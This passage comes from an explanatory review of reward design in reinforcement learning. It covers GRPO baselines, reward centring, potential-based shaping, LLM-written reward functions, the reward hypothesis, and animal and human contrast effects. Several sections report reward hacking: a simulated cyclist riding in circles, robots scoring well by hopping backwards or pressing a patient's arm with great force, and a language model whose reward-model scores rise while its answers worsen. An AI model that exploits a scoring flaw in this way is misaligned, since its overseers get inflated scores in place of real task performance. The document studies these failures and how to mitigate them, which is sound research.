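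The other persistent problem is groups with identical scores, which *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes become more common as the model improves. If a model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, eight independent answers will all be correct 43% of the time, rising to 92% at 99% accuracy. Much of the computation then goes into answers from which the model learns nothing. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) addresses this waste by varying the number of attempts per prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that a scoring rule also leaves little to learn from if it gives nearly all answers the same score, however many are wrong.

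GRPO also assigns credit crudely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces filler as much as the decisive step. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to GRPO being essentially REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and one reward at the end.

The training code compares the answers, and the model writes each one without access to the others' scores, so subtracting the expected reward does not make the model want to beat expectations. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a different design, in which the agent's reward itself includes the expectation.

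### Centring the rewards

GRPO suits tasks with a clear end, such as answering a question. An agent that runs a warehouse or a server has no final score to compare. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose that such an agent estimate its average reward per step and subtract it from every reward. The reason lies in how values behave when a task never ends. Each one splits into two parts:

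V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + Ṽ(s)

Here r̄ is the average reward per step under the agent's policy. The first part is the same for every state, so only the relative part, Ṽ(s), helps the agent choose where to go.

In one example, an agent cycles from state A to B to C and back to A. It earns a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the other two, so its average reward is 1 per step.

| γ | Shared part | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Relative part of A | Relative part of B | Relative part of C |
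|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

As γ approaches 1, the ordinary values grow very large, while the differences between states change little. At γ = 0.99, the best and worst states differ by about 2, and all states share a baseline value of 100. A 2% error in an estimate can hide that difference completely, and an agent that starts from zero has to learn the same 100 separately for every state.

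With centring, the temporal-difference error becomes

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent has to estimate r̄ as it learns. A running average of past rewards works if the agent is evaluating the policy it follows, but can be badly wrong otherwise. In one test, the agent moved right 70% of the time while evaluating a policy that moves right half the time, and its running average settled near 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. Naik and colleagues therefore prefer to adjust r̄ by a small multiple of δ, which gave a much better estimate.

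They tried this with Q-learning on a queueing problem. Jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. An accepted job earns a reward in proportion to its priority. Without centring, performance fell when the discount factor came close to 1. With centring it didn't, and at every discount factor the centred agent did at least as well as the ordinary one. The typical size of the learned values shows why:

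| Agent | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centring | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| With centring | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

At γ = 0.999, the ordinary agent's estimates were probably still climbing when training stopped. Its values at γ = 0.99 suggest an average reward of about 2.7 per step, which would put the final values near 2,700. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards changed how the ordinary agent learned but made almost no difference to the centred one.

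*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) repeated the test on larger problems, using five standard deep-learning algorithms on 15 simulated-robot tasks and six Atari games. Adding 100 to every reward made four algorithms lose between 55 and 96% of their margin over random behaviour on a task with a simulated running cheetah, and made three of the four do worse than random on a humanoid robot. PPO's performance fell too, even though it already subtracts a baseline, presumably because the network that estimates the baseline had to learn the offset first.

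Centring removed the harm from such offsets entirely. Without any offset, it still improved results on the robot tasks by 9 to 158% on average, depending on the algorithm. The 158% figure, for an algorithm called SAC, is misleading because nearly all of it comes from a swimming task on which plain SAC had barely learned anything. SAC's average gain on the other 14 tasks was 7%. Wan and colleagues also found that very high discount factors still hurt performance somewhat on these harder tasks, even with centring, an effect Naik and colleagues had not seen.

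### When a constant changes the task

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the average reward of every policy by c, so the best policy stays the same, though an agent that doesn't subtract the average reward may struggle to find it. If episodes can end, the constant adds c to the total reward for every step, so an agent that controls the episode's length can increase or decrease the amount it collects.

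Consider a robot that can finish a job in 3 steps or dawdle for 10, with no discounting.

| Reward per step | Total if it finishes in 3 steps | Total if it takes 10 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −10 | Finish quickly |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| +1 | 3 | 10 | Dawdle |

Each row differs from the one above only by a constant. Naik and colleagues warn that centring would cause this kind of damage in a task where the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so after subtraction every reward is 0 and every route is as good as any other. Conversely, an agent that earns +1 for each step it survives will try to die at once if someone subtracts 2 from each reward.

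A policy-gradient baseline does not change the agent's objective, even when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, because the algorithm subtracts it from the total reward that follows an action, not from the reward at every step. A language model, for example, decides when its answer ends. Adding 10 to the score of every answer in a GRPO group also raises the mean by 10, so the advantages stay the same, but adding a hundredth of a point for every token would reward the model for writing longer answers.

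### Rats that had been used to more

Animals also compare rewards with earlier ones, and in their case the comparison shows in behaviour. In 1928 the psychologist Elliott switched rats in a maze from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats slowed down, took more wrong turns and ended up slower than rats that had only ever received seeds. Leo Crespi found the same effect in 1942 when he cut the amount of food at the end of a straight runway. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes both experiments and uses the technical term for the effect, successive negative contrast.

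The effect grows with the size of the drop. *Negative contrast effect as a function of magnitude of reward decrement* describes an experiment in which five groups of 12 rats learned to run for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 food pellets, and then every group was given one pellet. The more pellets a group had been getting, the further its performance fell below that of the rats that had received one all along. Crespi also reported the reverse, an "elation effect" in which rats moved up to a larger reward ran faster than rats that had always had it. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing this at first, but later experiments found it reliably under suitable conditions, such as a long runway.

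Ordinary prediction-error learning cannot explain negative contrast. If a rat expects 16 pellets at the end of a runway and now finds one, its estimate falls towards one from above, so it should run at least as fast as a rat that has always expected one. Something else must make it run more slowly. According to Abram Amsel's frustration theory, disappointment is unpleasant and disrupts what the animal does, though researchers still dispute whether the effect reflects emotion. Frustration would also fit the results of the more recent *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, in which rats cut from four pellets to one held the bar down longer at each press, while rats that had always worked for one did not.

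### Neurons that rescale

Dopamine neurons subtract the expected reward and also seem to divide by the spread of likely rewards, much as GRPO does. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz recorded from these neurons in two monkeys that had learned which pictures predicted which amounts of juice (*Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, 2005).

The neurons showed this subtraction when one picture was followed by a reward of 0.05 or 0.15 ml, with equal chances, and another by 0.15 or 0.5 ml. The same 0.15 ml raised their firing after the first picture and lowered it after the second.

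The evidence for the division comes from an experiment in which each of three pictures was followed by juice half the time. The amount was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml, depending on the picture. When juice came, the prediction error was 0.025 ml for the smallest amount and 0.25 ml for the largest, but the neurons responded about equally to both. The standard deviations of the possible outcomes are also 0.025 and 0.25 ml, so dividing each error by its standard deviation gives +1 in both cases, the same as for a correct answer in the top row of the GRPO table. The neurons were not simply at their limit, because they responded differently to the three amounts when juice came without warning. Tobler and colleagues argue that a neuron with a limited range of firing rates does best to use that range for the outcomes that are likely at the moment. Their data gave only limited evidence that the neurons adjust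 to the spread of the rewards rather than to their average size.

Evidence from people is mixed. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which responses to prediction errors adapted to the variability of rewards in volunteers who took a placebo. The researchers found no significant adaptation overall when they included the groups that had taken drugs acting on dopamine.

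### Good choices in one context, bad ones in the next

Rescaling throws away information about absolute size, which can lead people to make mistakes. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people choose repeatedly between symbols in fixed pairs. The stake was €1 in some pairs and 10 cents in others, and people could win the money in some pairs and lose it in others. The better symbol in a pair won the money, or avoided the loss, 75% of the time, and the worse one 25%. Afterwards the participants chose between symbols from different pairs, with no feedback.

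The better of the two 10-cent symbols was worth an average of 7.5 cents per choice, and the worse of the two €1 symbols was worth 25 cents. In the final test, people chose that 10-cent symbol 71% of the time it was offered, but chose that €1 symbol only 41% of the time. They also tended to prefer a symbol that had lost them a little money, but less than its partner, to one that had won them a little.

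The model that fitted best mixes two ways of coding each outcome:

coded reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward

The relative reward is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse, whatever the stake, and the absolute reward is the amount in euros. On average ω was about 0.5, so the good 10-cent symbol is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.41, and the bad €1 symbol is worth 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.25. The model therefore gives the 10-cent symbol the higher value, which is the same mistake the participants made.

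But relative coding also helped while the options stayed in their original pairs. Two 10-cent symbols differ by only 5 cents per choice, which is easy to miss, and rescaling makes that difference as large as the one between the €1 symbols. People with a higher ω chose better between 10-cent symbols during learning but worse in the final test.

This resembles habituation but was not, because the pairs came up in mixed order and nobody saw the same pair for long. Relative coding grew stronger as people learned, and it was also stronger in those who had worked out that the symbols came in fixed pairs. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest instead that people set themselves a goal in each situation and value an outcome partly by whether it meets that goal, without rescaling anything. Winning $1 would then feel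 good when the alternative was nothing, but poor when the alternative was $10.

### The same bias in language models

Language models can learn from rewards listed in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that they also favour options that had looked good next to a poor alternative. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) then tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on five tasks adapted from human experiments. The models chose between "slot machines" in fixed groups, saw what each machine had paid, and finally chose between machines from different groups.

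In one task, a player who always picked the machine with the higher average payout would have chosen the one with the better relative record in 62.5% of the final choices. The models chose it in 72.1%, and in 92.6% when the prompt also stated which machine had paid more in each round. Across all tasks, these added comparisons raised accuracy during learning from 75 to 82% but lowered it in the final test from 77 to 73%, the same trade-off seen in people. The bias was significant in four of the five tasks with the comparisons, but in only two with the plain prompt. Hayes and colleagues also found early signs of relative coding inside a model that had only learned to predict text, so training on rewards is probably not the cause.

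Those models are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most of the models beat people at learning which decks of cards pay best, using strategies unlike human ones. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context still shifts newer models' choices in predictable ways, most of all in frontier models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models rated wins and losses differently depending on whether they saw them one at a time or side by side. But models may choose like people for different reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) traced one apparently human pattern to a strong tendency to follow the most recent outcomes. The newer experiments measured other effects of context, so they don't show whether current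 models would still pick the wrong slot machine.

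## Designing a reward function for a task

The obvious reward, one given for completing the task, often fails. In DoorKey, a small grid-world game, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. After 3,000 episodes of training on this reward alone, agents on an 8×8 grid reached the goal 2.3% of the time (Wang, Tang et al., 2026, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*). An agent that wanders at random almost never receives the reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

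Other task rewards come late or are hard to measure. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, reliably determines whether a finished proof is correct. But *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) notes that a reward based on this result is sparse and comes only at the end, so it does not show which steps were good. It is also hard to put numbers on what people care about. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example from earlier work, deciding how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Designers therefore often train on something other than the task reward. The simplest method is reward shaping, which adds bonuses for progress.

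### A bonus for riding in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned a reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost nothing when the circle took it away.

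Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last step into the goal, which gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier steps in the right direction. Going straight to the goal then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth forever.

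The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for every step back. A step forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as before the designer added anything.

### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

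F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an episode runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T. The shaping terms add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum of shaping rewards telescopes: Φ(s₁) appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), and every other potential except the first and last cancels in the same way. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy does not change. The same argument applies from any state, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions available in s equally. In a task that never ends, the factor γᵀ makes the last term approach 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

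In Klassen's example, potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four positions, and 0 for the goal, produce the bonuses and penalties of 3. Shaping raises the total reward for the direct route from 97 to 106. Any detour that ends at the goal also gains exactly 9.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The potential can be badly wrong without making a worse policy optimal. It can also change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so designers can improve it as they go.

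The condition on final states is easy to break by accident. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that it also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Otherwise an agent that is near the goal when time runs out keeps the reward it got for approaching, and it may earn more reward by hovering there than by finishing.

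The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In principle, the ideal potential is the optimal value function. The shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) then has the same form as the temporal-difference error, and it is 0 for every best action and negative for any other (on average, if outcomes are random), so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. But Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial Q-values, so the benefit depends on those initial values. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential on a 25×25 grid. With initial Q-values near 0, the agent learned quickly. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the good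 ones, and if they start too low, it may keep repeating the first mediocre action it tried.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary bonuses with potential-based ones on a realistic humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses gave only a marginal gain in speed but were much less sensitive to changes of scale. *TACO* (2026) adds a potential-based reward when training a language model to use tools, but the rescaling in GRPO breaks the exact conditions of the proof. The paper therefore uses the theorem as a reason for choosing this kind of bonus, without claiming that the best policy stays the same.

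### Searching for the best training reward

The shaping theorem protects the best policy, but an agent with limited time or memory may never get close to that policy. Such an agent might do better with a reward that changes what is optimal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this into a search problem:

r* = the training reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

The history h covers everything that happens to an agent as it learns from a reward function r in a randomly chosen environment. F(h), which Singh and colleagues call fitness, is the task reward for that history. Because h includes the agent's early mistakes, they count against r. The best r depends on the agent as well as the task.

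In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, agents lived on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added 1 to the task reward. Eating kept hunger away for one step, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. Drinking earned no task reward. The researchers tested 3,240 training rewards on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps, and the table shows the best one.

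| Agent's condition | Task reward per step | Best training reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best training reward penalises thirst by 0.04 while the agent is hungry, although the task reward ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst also included such a penalty. A much larger penalty made the agents do worse, because they drank when they should have been eating. The higher reward for being thirsty in the last two rows probably means little, because the agents were so rarely free of hunger.

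With unlimited time, a Q-learning agent would have learned from the task reward alone that water makes eating possible. With the thirst penalty, the agent did not have to learn this within one lifetime. The location of the water changed between environments, so each agent still had to learn where to find it.

In the second experiment, food appeared only in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 training rewards gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents trained on it opened boxes even while they were empty, and when food appeared, they collected it at close to their full rate from the start. An observer might describe opening the empty boxes as play. Singh and colleagues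 treat the smaller penalty as an example of intrinsic reward, a category that also includes the more familiar novelty bonuses.

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed training reward can make up for an agent's limitations. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they replaced exhaustive search with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent learns. Dubey and colleagues later used the same framework to search for rewards that depend on expectations.

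### Rewards written by language models

Trying every option works when a reward consists of four numbers, but a reward for a robot hand is a small program, and there are too many possible programs to test. Eureka, a system published in 2024, has a language model write these programs. The model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then proposes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best and shows the model statistics from the training run so that it can write an improved version. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The proposals vary a lot in quality. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the best of eight first attempts produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

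*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of many successors to Eureka, gives the language model three roles: inventing new rewards, stabilising the best one and combining good ones. It also keeps a permanent pool of the five best rewards. On six robot tasks, it scored an average of 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where the human-written rewards supplied with the simulator score 1. Most of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet, on which the human-written reward worked very badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka.

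*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, but the other five methods were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as saving the policy from the point in training where it earned the most. Two combinations of simple choices outranked all six methods. In this field, an improvement on one set of tasks evidently predicts little about results on another.

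Wang and colleagues found two recurring errors in these rewards. In "reward flooding", the agent collects bonuses without finishing the task, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist. In the other, the language model misunderstands the simulator's interface and rewards the wrong event. In a game where the agent must cross a strip of lava, agents trained on the model's first attempt at a reward succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents trained on the task reward alone.

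When Wang and colleagues had the model revise its code after short test runs, using a description of likely faults, success on the 8×8 DoorKey game rose to 97.6%. Much of the gain came from the description. When the first attempt also used it, revising no longer gave a statistically reliable advantage for any of three language models on either of two games.

A more basic problem is that all these searches compare policies using a score that may not measure good behaviour. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. The researchers then wrote scripts that made the robot hop backwards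 or rock on the spot, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

This study was small, with only two raters, but it does not take a large sample to confirm that a robot got a good walking score by hopping backwards. The fault lies in the score used in place of the task reward, F in the formula of Singh and colleagues. A better search for training rewards cannot correct this fault and may well find rewards that exploit it more thoroughly.

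### Scores for language models

Developers of language models use rubrics as well as reward models and programs that check answers. A rubric is a list of criteria on which a judge, usually another language model, marks each answer.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that training on human feedback can make incorrect answers more convincing, and that longer answers can account for much of the training's apparent benefit. Checking only the final answer can reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Rubrics can cover the intermediate steps, but the judge has to recognise a bad step.

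Fu and colleagues' own experiments show how bad the damage from a learned reward model can be. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using a reward model that agreed with the recorded human preferences about 70% of the time. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the answers got worse, a clear case of reward hacking. (Whether such training also makes a model want high scores is a different question.) Fu and colleagues concluded that the training reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their formula is

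training reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer to the same prompt from the model as it was before this training. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Increasing the lead from 4 points to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the model has almost no incentive to push an already high score to an extreme one.

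The next table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, corrected for length.

| Training reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score limited to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
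| Fu and colleagues' formula | 70.8% |

A model that had not changed would score 50%. In the second row, subtracting the average reward as a baseline did nothing to prevent hacking. The third row shows that a limit does not always help either, presumably because this one, unlike a fixed reference answer, rose with the mean as the hacking progressed.

The formula does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest, so training can still exploit a flaw in the reward model. It mainly delays the problem. Fu and colleagues report that the best version of the model during training was not much better than without the formula, but quality stayed high for longer, which made it easier for developers to stop at a good point. The flattening also makes the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model count for more relative to the reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, now the more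 common method. One of the four base models they tried, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse even when trained on the raw score.

This levelling-off depends on how high a single answer scores. The next answer can earn just as much however many good ones came before, so the resemblance to satiation is superficial.

### Can one number express every goal?

Shaping and reward search both assume that the designer's goal can be expressed as a numerical score. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

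Abel and colleagues treated a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if the acceptable policies all earn the highest possible value and every other policy earns less. They found that *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on earlier events, cannot express some tasks.

To see why, suppose an agent alternates between rooms A and B regardless of its actions, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to use a different colour in each room, so the acceptable policies are red in A with blue in B, and blue in A with red in B. A policy's value is the reward for its choice in A plus the reward for its choice in B. Together, the two acceptable policies use each button once in each room. So do the two unacceptable policies (all red and all blue), which means the two pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable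 policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must earn it too.

Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also generated random tasks in small environments, and nearly every condition they tried produced some that no reward could express. They supplied an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. More worrying for designers, they showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

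The two-room problem disappears if the agent's state includes the last colour it pressed, because the agent can then be rewarded for switching. Abel and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on what the state records. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The table's examples for continuity and the last axiom are not from their paper.

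| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if they are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B does not change which is better | Avoiding risk for its own sake |
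| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a death, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | The same first step before A and B can only scale the preference between them | Always moving in the same direction |

The last axiom is the new one. Write u(h) for how good a history h is, and t·h for the same history with the step t placed before it. The axiom then leads to

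u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the familiar sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount factor may depend on the step. For two histories A and B, it follows that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Now take the goal of always moving in the same direction. Ten steps north and ten steps east are equally good, so their difference is 0, and it should still be 0 if both histories begin with one more step north. But eleven steps north satisfy the goal, and one step north followed by ten steps east does not.

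If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, one number per step is still enough, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. The dispute is then about whether the first four axioms are reasonable, an old argument in decision theory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when rewards can express three kinds of task that often cause trouble: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and tasks that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

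Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Which goals a reward can express therefore depends on what counts as a goal and on how the rewards combine. On this view, whether the hypothesis is true depends on the definitions used, and the theorems of 2021 and 2022 do not contradict each other.

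Designers make ordinary mistakes more often than they run into these limits. The goal of reaching a destination by bicycle can satisfy all five axioms, but Randløv and Alstrøm still wrote a reward for it that encouraged the agent to ride in circles.

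## Rewards that depend on expectations and aspirations

A training reward can also depend on what the agent already expects, or on a standard the designer wants it to beat. The idea comes from research on human happiness. People seem to judge what they get partly against what they are used to and partly against what they hope for, and these comparisons often make them unhappy without any obvious benefit.

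### Lottery winners

The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the non-winners at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The accident victims' average was clearly lower, at 2.96, though popular accounts often say they were as happy as everyone else.

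With 22 people in each group, only a gap of at least about 0.6 standard deviations would have been statistically significant. The researchers interviewed each person just once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, conducted 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking over more than a decade. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations. At that rate, a study the size of the 1978 one would probably fail to detect the effect of a million dollars. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller than the effect on life satisfaction.

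Hedonic adaptation occurs, but it is often incomplete and varies with the event. Using 20 years of German surveys, Andrew Clark and colleagues found in 2008 that life satisfaction returned to its earlier level after marriage, divorce or the death of a spouse, but that men hardly adapted to unemployment.

### A reward with three parts

Dubey and colleagues asked what such adaptation might be good for. Like Singh and colleagues, they searched for the training reward that earns an agent the most task reward over its lifetime. Their candidates all had the form

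training reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward for the current step, and Q is the agent's previous estimate for the action it has just taken. The designer sets the aspiration level ρ, and the weights lie between 0 and 1. The middle term resembles the temporal-difference error but leaves out the value of the next state.

The agents lived on a 7×7 grid with walls. One square held food, worth 1 for every step the agent spent there. Two squares held poison, worth −1, and two were sinkholes that were hard to leave. One move in ten did not go in the chosen direction. All agents used Q-learning with initial estimates of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and exploration rates, on 100 versions of each world. The table shows the total task reward of the best agent of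 each kind, rounded to the nearest ten.

| World | r only | r − Q only | r − ρ only | r − Q and r − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,320 | 1,450 | 2,100 | 2,070 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 380 | 380 | 770 | 760 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,480 | 2,670 | 2,850 |

The aspiration level made by far the largest difference. It helped because every step without food brought a negative reward, which pushed the estimates for actions the agent had already tried below 0. Untried actions were still at 0, so the agent preferred them and kept moving into new territory. Until it first reached the food, the agent that learned from r alone rated every square except the poison at 0, so it wandered at random.

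Adding expectations to an aspiration level helped only when the food moved, and the evidence for this benefit is modest. The combined reward led by about 180 points, which is roughly twice the standard error of the difference if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The search also had ten times as many weightings to choose from for the combined reward, and the researchers scored the winning weightings on the same 100 worlds they had used to select them.

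On a larger 13×13 grid, where food was harder to find, expectations helped more. The best agent with an aspiration level alone earned 103. Adding r − Q raised this to 130, and the best agent with all three terms earned 134. Agents without an aspiration level did very badly.

### Where the estimates settle

To explain these results, Dubey and colleagues use a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, an aspiration level of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that stays at the food receives the same task reward at every step, so its estimate settles at the point where the error is zero. With each term that is in use given a weight of 1, the learning rule implies the following:

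- For r alone, Q = 1 + 0.99Q, so Q = 100.
- For r − ρ, Q = 0.05 + 0.99Q, so Q = 5.
- For r − Q plus r − ρ, Q = (1 − Q) + 0.05 + 0.99Q, so Q = 1.05/1.01, or about 1.04.

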